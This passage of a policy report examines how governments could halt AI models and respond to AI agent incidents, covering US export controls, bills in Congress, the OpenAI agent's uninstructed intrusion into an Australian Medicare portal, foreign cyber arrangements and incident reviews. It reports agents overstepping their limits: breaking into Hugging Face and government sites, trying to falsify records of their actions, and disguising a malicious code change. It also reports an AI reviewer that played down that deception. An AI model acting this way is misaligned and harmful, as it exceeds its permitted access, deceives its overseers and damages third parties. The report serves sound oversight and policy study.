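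The FTC's main advantage is that it can compel answers, which neither CISA nor the Commerce Department's testing centre can. It is less suited to an emergency. It can ask a judge for a temporary order, but its investigations often take more than a year. They usually end in a settlement, which can still change how a company works. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could affect how it designs its models.

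### Voluntary access before release

Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have made this compulsory without a statute.

In practice, refusing soon became difficult. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had created an involuntary licensing system. That description fits the incentives, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company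 that disagreed with the government, but it fits the law less well because refusing would have broken no rule.

By 4 October, AI companies had also signed an accord at the White House. The government can't directly enforce a voluntary promise, but specific public commitments would still have some legal weight, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception if it misleads customers.

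### Speed against fit

The government can act quickly under laws written for other purposes because Congress has already passed them. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to take two models offline worldwide on a Friday night. If a model really were helping attackers shut down hospitals, officials would be right to use export controls rather than wait for a better law.

However, export controls apply to foreigners, so the letter itself did not stop American criminals from using Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, which also took the models away from people defending American networks. An export-control letter would have been even less useful against the Hugging Face intrusion, because the danger came from OpenAI's own tests, not from foreign customers.

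Companies also struggle to challenge an export control in time. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies' actions, so a challenger has to make narrower arguments, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The June controls lasted 18 days, and Legion sued on the eleventh day. A short order can end before a judge rules on it, and the next company then has no ruling to clarify its rights.

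It was also unclear who was in charge. In June, the NSA's director was to decide which models the executive order covered, Commerce was deciding who could use Anthropic's models, and the White House was reviewing OpenAI's partners. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed a lack of preparation, including a failure to hire experts.

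In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what evidence officials should need and who should check their decision.

### Three bills in Congress

Three main proposals from members of Congress would give the government its own power to stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with the June letter. Its entry for the FRONTIER Act uses the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

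| Power | Who could order a halt | On what finding | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Commerce secretary | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence could use the model | Hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | After officials learn of the danger, for example from an audit or incident report |
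| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | The model has not earned approval | No emergency order needed before release, because the developer must wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | The model is dangerous | Potentially fast, with government evaluators inside the company; most measures would take 18 months to start |

Unless Congress decided otherwise, a company could challenge a halt under any of these bills through ordinary judicial review, from which export controls are mostly exempt. A judge could cancel an order that was arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. This would be fairer but could be slow. Anthropic won a preliminary order against the supply-chain label in 17 days but waited more than five months for a final ruling.

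The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model behind most of the attack was an unreleased prototype. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development as well, but the theft of five datasets falls far short of a catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act looks the most useful, because government evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision to continue testing on 27 June, and the company would have been liable for its agents' unintended actions against Hugging Face.

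A halt order also works only if the company can carry it out. In July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced that month, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Neither the bill nor a halt order could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

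None of the three main proposals was law in early December 2026. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws.

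Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities should help, but they fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. Trump said in September that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax", so he may not sign a strong bill.

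A narrow emergency power might attract more support than a full system of regulation. Congress could let the commerce secretary pause a test or a release for up to 14 days, after giving the company a written finding and the evidence for it. Ongoing unauthorised access to other people's computers would justify a pause, even if there were no risk of catastrophe. A judge would hear the company's objections within three days, and only a court could extend the order. Officials would sometimes pause a harmless model, but the company would know who had made the decision and what it had to fix.

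## How other governments divide the work

An American power to pause AI tests would not help a foreign government that did not know an American company's agents had entered its systems. Australia was in that position for most of the summer of 2026. Its experience is the best public evidence of how a government outside the United States handles an intrusion that no one instructed an AI to carry out. Britain, Japan, China and the European Union have each divided the work differently. One way to judge their arrangements is to ask what each would have changed in Australia.

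### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use one of the agency's websites, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to look up totals such as spending on a type of treatment. The website holds no patient records.

In June, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending in an internal test. The model lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, dates the Medicare breach to between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some accounts give that date.

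The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the Medicare portal's public reporting page would pass instructions to the server without requiring an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had decided to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

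Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while searching the records of its past tests, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly.

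| Stage | Approximate length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| From that record to the email | 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the cyber coordinator | 9 days | Services Australia |
| From then to the public announcement | 5 days | Central government |

OpenAI said it spent the second period, which lasted 29 days, "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A legal reporting deadline could have removed most of those 29 days, but not the 54 days before them.

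Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email to Services Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search some 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Other governments are likely to receive similar emails.

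Albanese called the direct effects minor, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached personal information. Marles said that the agent's visits to three other government websites seemed normal, but OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. The problem was that Services Australia didn't know anyone had been inside the portal. Recovery wasn't an issue because the portal kept working, although an earlier audit by the Australian National Audit Office had found that the agency had only partly put effective arrangements in place for recovering from cyber incidents.

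### Who took charge in Canberra

Australia's written plans prepared it better than the United States for a cyber incident with no attacker. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* defines a cyber incident as one or more "unwanted or unexpected event(s)" that could affect a network or its data, so officials need not find a culprit before they act. If a crisis doesn't match any hazard on the official list, the prime minister's department works with the emergency management agency to choose a coordinating agency according to where the harm mainly falls, a fallback that the US Directive 41 lacks.

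The Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* puts the Minister for Cyber Security in charge during a cyber crisis, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator organises the agencies' response.

These arrangements are for crises, however, and a flaw in an old statistics website did not look like one. Services Australia handled the email like any other tip about a vulnerability. That was a reasonable way to get the flaw fixed, but it meant the people responsible for determining whether OpenAI's agents had entered other government systems didn't hear about the problem for more than a week.

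The work then spread quickly across several agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation, and Services Australia repaired its own systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department ran a "rapid review" with five other bodies, including ASD and the cyber coordinator. That put the department in charge of the review, but it is less clear that any one agency was in charge of the incident.

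The Australian Federal Police hardly took part. The government had asked its taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, but in early November the police said they had received no formal report of one, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

ASD could in principle have acted against an attacker, because it both defends Australian networks and breaks into foreign ones. Its governing law lets it disrupt cybercrime by "people or organisations outside Australia", wording that fits a foreign gang better than a program that nobody sent. Since 2021 the federal police have also been able to get warrants to alter or delete data in order to disrupt serious crimes. Neither power could have helped in this case, because the agent had finished months earlier.

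On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could fine AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The review recommended only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory, although news reports said this would happen. Ministers don't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. Another recommendation would stop information that developers disclose about near misses from being used against them, which could make them more willing to search their own records.

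The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent". A company could be guilty if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended a break-in, so the crime would close much the same gap as the American bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy.

The government has not published the review. Marles said it showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", which is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that the government learned about from the intruder's developer.

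Australia's crisis framework still has no separate entry for AI incidents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says existing arrangements will cover major AI incidents and promises to consider who should do what. It is part of a national AI plan that predates the breach. In October, the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report did name "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

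### Britain's defenders inside a spy agency

Britain went further than the United States in joining cyber defence to intelligence. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps companies and public bodies respond to serious attacks, has been part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ since it opened in 2016. An analyst who sees a foreign server attacking a British hospital can tell the hospital's defenders without sending the information to a separate department. Much of this information is secret, however, so the NCSC has to decide what it can tell the hospital.

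A third body, the National Cyber Force, carries out offensive operations. The government created it in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the Ministry of Defence and the ministry's science laboratory. The National Crime Agency investigates cybercrime and can also disrupt criminals directly. In 2024 it led an international operation that took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit.

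British law also fits an AI agent with no sponsor better than most American statutes do. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ may interfere with computers in the interests of national security without naming a foreign power as the opponent. A minister must authorise such an operation. For many warrants, a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must also approve the minister's decision, though in urgent cases this can happen afterwards.

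The National Cyber Force's methods are less suited to AI-driven threats. Its 2023 paper, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, describes a "doctrine of cognitive effect", which means changing how adversaries think and behave, for example by making them distrust their own information or technology. That could work on the operator of an AI agent, but if there is no operator, the force would have to disable machines instead.

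The AI Security Institute is outside this structure, in the science and technology department. It tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking and escaping human control, and probably understands them better than any other part of the British government. But it depends on developers' cooperation and can't order them to stop a test. It could quickly disclose Claude's unauthorised actions in its tests because it was running them, but it wouldn't have the same view of a test at a developer's offices.

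In a large emergency in Britain, one department normally leads, usually the one responsible for the affected sector, and ministers meet in a committee called COBR. Health officials would lead if an AI agent shut down hospitals. If it moved between banks, hospitals and power companies, ministers would have to choose which department led. In 2023, the National Risk Register listed AI among "chronic", or long-term, risks rather than among the sudden emergencies for which it sets out a worst-case scenario.

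Australia's experience is a warning for Britain because ASD is organised much like GCHQ. ASD had both defenders and hackers, but that did not help while the report sat in another agency's inbox.

### Japan's shared power to disable servers

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications and restricts the use of force, so for years its officials could do little about a cyberattack except repair the damage. In May 2025 the parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They let the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter a computer being used in an attack and neutralise it, even in peacetime.

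The procedure for disabling a server works roughly like this:

1. Specially designated police officers identify a computer involved in an attack. They must conclude that leaving it alone could cause serious harm to people's lives, health or property, and that the need is urgent.
2. They ask an independent commission for approval. If there is no time, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards.
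3. If the computer seems to be abroad, they consult the foreign minister before acting.
4. The officers tell the computer's administrator to remove the danger, or do it themselves over the network.
5. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join in if the attack threatens important systems and the police need the military's special skills or information. The body that oversees the police must request or agree to this.

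The same commission supervises the government's monitoring of internet traffic. Officials may analyse technical data, such as network addresses and commands, from communications that cross Japan's borders. They are not allowed to read the content of messages or monitor traffic that stays inside the country. An attacker who rents servers in Tokyo to attack a Japanese company could therefore escape this monitoring, as the SolarWinds hackers escaped the NSA by using American servers.

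The two routes suit different AI-driven threats. The police can act because of the danger a computer poses, so they could probably disable a server running an agent that nobody controls. The prime minister, however, can send in the Self-Defense Forces only after finding that someone outside Japan is behind a highly organised and planned attack. That requirement fits an attack by a Chinese or Russian intelligence service. An agent that had escaped from a test might have no such person behind it, and Japan could have to respond without its military's hackers.

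The government set 1 October 2026 as the date when the police and the military could start disabling servers, and the traffic monitoring must begin by November 2027. For about a year, therefore, officials may be able to disable servers without the full monitoring system meant to show them where to act. No operation under the new powers seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Japan's new law would not have changed much in the Medicare case. The agent needed only about an hour, and a few files of statistics would not have met the test of serious harm. The foreign minister might also have objected to disabling an American developer's servers when officials could have phoned the company instead. Any operation abroad would still have needed a justification under international law.

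### What China has written down

China is the clearest example of a government that has put AI in its emergency plan. In February 2025, its new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger that needs broad monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

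China's Emergency Response Law, Zhang and colleagues explain, has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied these phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, and assess their own response after an emergency.

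China also has some binding rules alongside these guidelines. Developers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Since November 2025, organisations have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates the response to cyber incidents, while the police investigate crimes. The armed forces have had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024. Very little is public about which of these bodies may disable a server abroad or who would approve it.

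The plan names AI, but the Emergency Response Law recognises only natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public-security incidents such as terrorist attacks. If an AI agent broke into a power company, officials would still have to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, much as American officials would.

The TC260 guidelines also advise companies that offer AI services, so they are poorly suited to a developer's private test. Zhang and colleagues found that China's measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes during research and development remained underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers set danger thresholds in advance and commit to safety measures for each one. Although they advocate this approach, their reading of the existing rules is consistent with the rules' focus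 on public services.

There is even less evidence about how the system performs. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. No Chinese developer seems to have publicly described an uninstructed intrusion by its agents. This could mean that none has happened, that nobody has looked, or that the authorities kept one quiet. China has dealt with many floods and epidemics under the four-phase system, but that experience provides little evidence of whether its officials could find and stop an AI agent.

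### Two sets of rules in the European Union

In the European Union, national governments handle cyberattacks, and EU bodies mainly help them work together. The EU's cyber crisis blueprint, which member states adopted as a recommendation in June 2025, describes how national response teams share technical information through one network and crisis managers coordinate through another, EU-CyCLONe. The most serious cases go to ministers. The blueprint is not binding and gives no EU body command over national agencies.

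The EU has no cyber force. When necessary, national police, intelligence services or armed forces disable an attacker's server under their own countries' laws, and Europol helps police forces coordinate.

A separate law, the AI Act, covers AI incidents. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. The Act also has reporting rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the requirements for those uses until at least December 2027.

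A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. Developers that sign it promise to report serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

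If a five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it did. But OpenAI could have argued that reading a few files was not a serious breach, or that the Act didn't apply because it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market and this one was running in an internal test. European regulators have not yet settled publicly how far the duty to report extends to such tests.

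The bigger weakness is that the report goes to the AI Office, which regulates developers but does not repair networks or chase attackers. The office would have to pass an urgent report to the national response teams, which belong to a different system with its own law and deadlines. Victims in critical sectors already report to those teams, with a first warning due within 24 hours. But in a case like Medicare, where the victim has noticed nothing, the teams would depend entirely on the AI Office to pass the report on.

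### Which handovers disappear

The table compares the five arrangements. Its last column covers only plans for emergencies, since all five governments have other policies on AI.

| Government | Who leads in a cyber crisis | Who may disrupt an attacker | Are AI incidents named in the emergency plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Minister for Cyber Security, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator | ASD abroad; federal police under warrant | No, but the plan has a rule for unlisted hazards |
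| Britain | Usually the department for the affected sector, with technical help from the NCSC | National Cyber Force; National Crime Agency | AI appears as a long-term risk, not an emergency |
| Japan | National Cybersecurity Office, in the cabinet secretariat, coordinates | Police, joined by the Self-Defense Forces in the gravest cases | The 2025 laws cover cyberattacks without a separate category for AI |
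| China | Cyberspace Administration coordinates | Mostly undisclosed | Yes |
| European Union | National governments, coordinating through EU-CyCLONe | National police, intelligence services and armed forces | The AI Act handles them separately from the cyber blueprint |

Britain's GCHQ and Australia's ASD each watch foreign hackers and defend networks at home, so neither country needs the handover that takes place between the NSA and CISA in the United States. This should help most against foreign intelligence services. It helps less when the evidence is in a developer's test records, because neither agency has those until someone asks for them.

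Japan has gone furthest in combining police and military work. Both can operate on the same server under the same supervision, so officials don't have to start again under a different law when a suspected crime turns out to be a state attack. But the prime minister still has to decide who is behind an attack before sending in the military, so officials still face part of the attribution problem, but later.

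The EU requires developers to report incidents to the AI Office, but the Office must then find the agency that can act. Australia could create the same problem if its planned regulator doesn't pass incident reports on at once. China has combined the hazards in one plan, but outsiders can't tell whether this would help its agencies work together.

None of the five seems to have a general rule that a developer whose agents break into an organisation must tell that organisation directly. Many countries have no working system for reporting AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

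Of these governments, only Australia has publicly dealt with an AI agent that broke into a government network without being instructed to, and that intrusion was mild and already over. As far as the public record shows, neither Japan nor Britain has yet had to use its power to disable a server against an AI agent that was still spreading. The Australian case suggests a cheap improvement that any of these governments could make before they face such an agent. They could give AI developers one emergency contact, staffed day and night, and require whoever answers to alert the police, the cyber defenders and the affected agency at the same time.

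## Rehearsing the response and learning from incidents

An emergency contact is useful only if the person who answers knows what to do next. A usable plan for an AI incident covers what counts as an emergency, who makes decisions, and whom to call at AI developers and cloud companies. It also covers how to contain the agents in stages and how responders can talk to each other if their usual networks fail.

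### What should start the response

Researchers define loss of control differently, so their response plans would start at different points. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. The researchers were worried about any powerful system that becomes capable of escaping human control, so a test result could start a response before a system escaped. In one of their scenarios, tests show that a model can find flaws in the software containing it, and the developer's safety staff fear that it will copy itself to another data centre. They recommended writing "red-lines" or triggers for such events into formal plans.

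In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no clear threshold at which such a failure should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment could fail if the AI had gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed.

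Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework uses a narrower definition, which requires that AI systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The framework does not cover how officials would detect an incident or confirm that it was real.

Each definition would treat the Hugging Face intrusion differently. A red line for hacking ability could have triggered a response before OpenAI's agents broke out. RAND's definition might have applied once the agents had escaped oversight, although officials could have argued about whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic. Gruetzemacher's definition would not have applied, because OpenAI could stop the agents with fairly little effort once it understood what they were doing.

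A plan would therefore work better with triggers that a duty officer can check. The lowest trigger could be that an agent has got outside the systems it is allowed to use and nobody has confirmed that it has stopped. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI staff had seen this by late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Higher triggers could be that agents have entered a second organisation, that they are still running after an attempt to stop them, or that lives are at risk.

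The lowest trigger would produce many false alarms. A single METR report in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The lowest trigger should therefore lead only to a phone call and a quick check. Even this limited response would depend on developers telling the government, which American law mostly doesn't require at such a low level.

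### Containing the agents in stages

Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three severity classes, with different measures depending on whether an AI is deliberately undermining human control or people have lost control by accident.

| Severity class | Deliberate resistance by the AI | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at checkpoints |
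| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying it computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent an existential disaster | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting the links between their infrastructure |

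There are two columns because an AI resisting control will adapt to what responders do, so people have to authorise each step and check the result. Accidents are more likely to stop once the connection between the systems is broken, so automatic cut-offs can deal with them quickly.

OpenAI's agents don't fit neatly into either column. Gruetzemacher counts unplanned coordination between agents as accidental, but these agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. At class 0 the distinction hardly matters, since isolating the affected systems makes sense either way. It would matter more at class 1, where a resisting AI might learn to avoid the automatic cut-offs.

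Most incidents so far have needed only the mildest measures. The developer stops the test, cancels the agents' credentials and saves the logs. If the agents have reached rented machines, the hosting company isolates those machines and copies their disks before wiping them. Officials should consider cutting off a data centre or part of a network only if these steps fail, and should first check which hospitals and other essential services depend on it.

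Gruetzemacher also separates containing a threat from removing it, and warns against relaxing containment too early. OpenAI made this mistake in July, when it repaired its compromised server and restarted the tests too soon.

### Decision-makers, contacts and communications

A plan should assign the decision to a post rather than a named person, and list deputies who can take over. The post can fall vacant without warning. This happened in November, when the National Cyber Director left after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026) in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. The plan should therefore list the steps a deputy may take without consulting anyone.

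The government needs a phone number for someone at each developer who has the authority to stop a test at night. Australia discovered that a general security inbox isn't enough. The government needs a similar contact at cloud companies who can isolate a machine and preserve its contents. It should also take calls from worried employees. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, some staff expect their company to take a dangerous risk but don't know whom to tell. The RAND report recommends disclosure channels with protection for whistleblowers.

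Responders may be unable to rely on their usual communications because the network is down or because an intruder is reading their messages. CISA runs services that give emergency officials' phone calls priority, but these need a working telephone network. It also coordinates a system of high-frequency radio stations that can carry messages without phones or the internet. An intruder reading responders' messages is a realistic risk too, since Metz and Stone report that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face's internal messaging service. Responders should set up separate accounts and phone numbers in advance, outside the networks they may have to investigate.

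### Official plans since 2024

When Wasil and colleagues wrote in July 2024, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. Their recommendations included a hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency, government auditors inside AI companies, a dedicated emergency unit and regular drills.

The government has since learned more about the models themselves. The June 2026 executive order created a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities, as the National Law Review explains. But there seems to be no dedicated emergency unit or hotline, and most outside scrutiny of OpenAI after July depended on the company's invitation.

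In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI-related security incidents. It mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tampering with its data. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for changes to CISA's general incident-response playbooks, including a requirement that agencies' security chiefs consult the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CISA does not seem to have published a revised version.

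These documents would be more useful to a federal agency whose own chatbot came under attack than to one that had agents from a developer's test on its network. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, says no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It also points out that the reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union do not provide a response.

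### What the exercises tested

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an AI crisis simulation in Washington. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI.

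According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the players in a workshop struggled to verify the intelligence and to decide what response would be proportionate. One of them, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for these events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. The institute concluded that existing crisis management may not suit such fast and ambiguous threats. This testimony is useful but weak evidence, because it comes from a single workshop and the institute did not report how long decisions took or which ones were wrong.

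The federal government held a larger discussion in January 2026, when more than 60 cyber leaders from civilian agencies reviewed their procedures for gaps and overlaps that faster and larger attacks could expose. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, called the meeting a first for the government and said agencies were already making some improvements, FedScoop reported. He also said existing policies, largely written after earlier cyberattacks, did not account for the risks of AI.

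Duffy did not say what the gaps were, so outsiders can't check whether agencies have closed them. He described an exercise about attacks on federal agencies, and nothing in his account suggests that AI developers took part. The exercise may well have prepared agencies for criminals with AI agents, but it would have done less to prepare them for a case like Hugging Face, in which the victim and the developer each held half the evidence.

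An exercise could test that problem. One team would receive the victim's logs and another the developer's test records, and neither would know that the two incidents were connected. The organisers would record how long the teams took to make the connection and whether a government agency helped. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, by contrast, tested what senior officials would decide once somebody had told them who was responsible.

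### Reviewing an incident afterwards

Before 2025, the United States had a body for learning from major cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, partly on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The cyber board's members came from government and industry. In 2024 it published a review of an intrusion in which Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior American officials' email. The board called the intrusion preventable. Although it could not compel anyone to give evidence, its questions led Microsoft to correct a public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained the key.

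In January 2025 Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, according to an advocacy blog post, *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026). Trump does not seem to have revoked Biden's order, but there is no sign that the department has appointed new members. So no official review board was available to investigate when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

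#### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI instead brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They had planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records after they pointed out gaps in the evidence. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

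OpenAI set the scope of the report, which covered 26 June to 13 July. That scope left out the warnings in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The limits kept METR from investigating why the agents followed each other's requests so readily. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it. METR also copied the main message board after the later break-in, during which agents had gained control of the machines that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

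METR did much of its analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, the model suggested the behaviour was less worrying because other agents had approved it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

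Shortly before its visit to OpenAI, METR had said it wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, The Decoder reports. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR got most of the relevant transcripts and answers from staff. But its investigators could not query the unreleased model that had carried out about 95 percent of the attack activity, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley.

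#### The Senate inquiry

On 9 September Senator Hawley, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). According to MeriTalk, he asked for a complete timeline, source code, logs, internal communications and the company's agreements with its outside investigators. He also asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after the early warnings, which METR had not been allowed to examine. Full answers from OpenAI would therefore fill many of the gaps in METR's report.

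However, the letter was only a request, and neither Hawley nor OpenAI seems to have published the company's answers. The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before the answers were due. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, while Hawley concentrated on making developers pay for harm. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

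The Senate can compel evidence by subpoena, but Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control in January. His successor could drop the inquiry or expand it. Democrats have promised many investigations of technology companies, although some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

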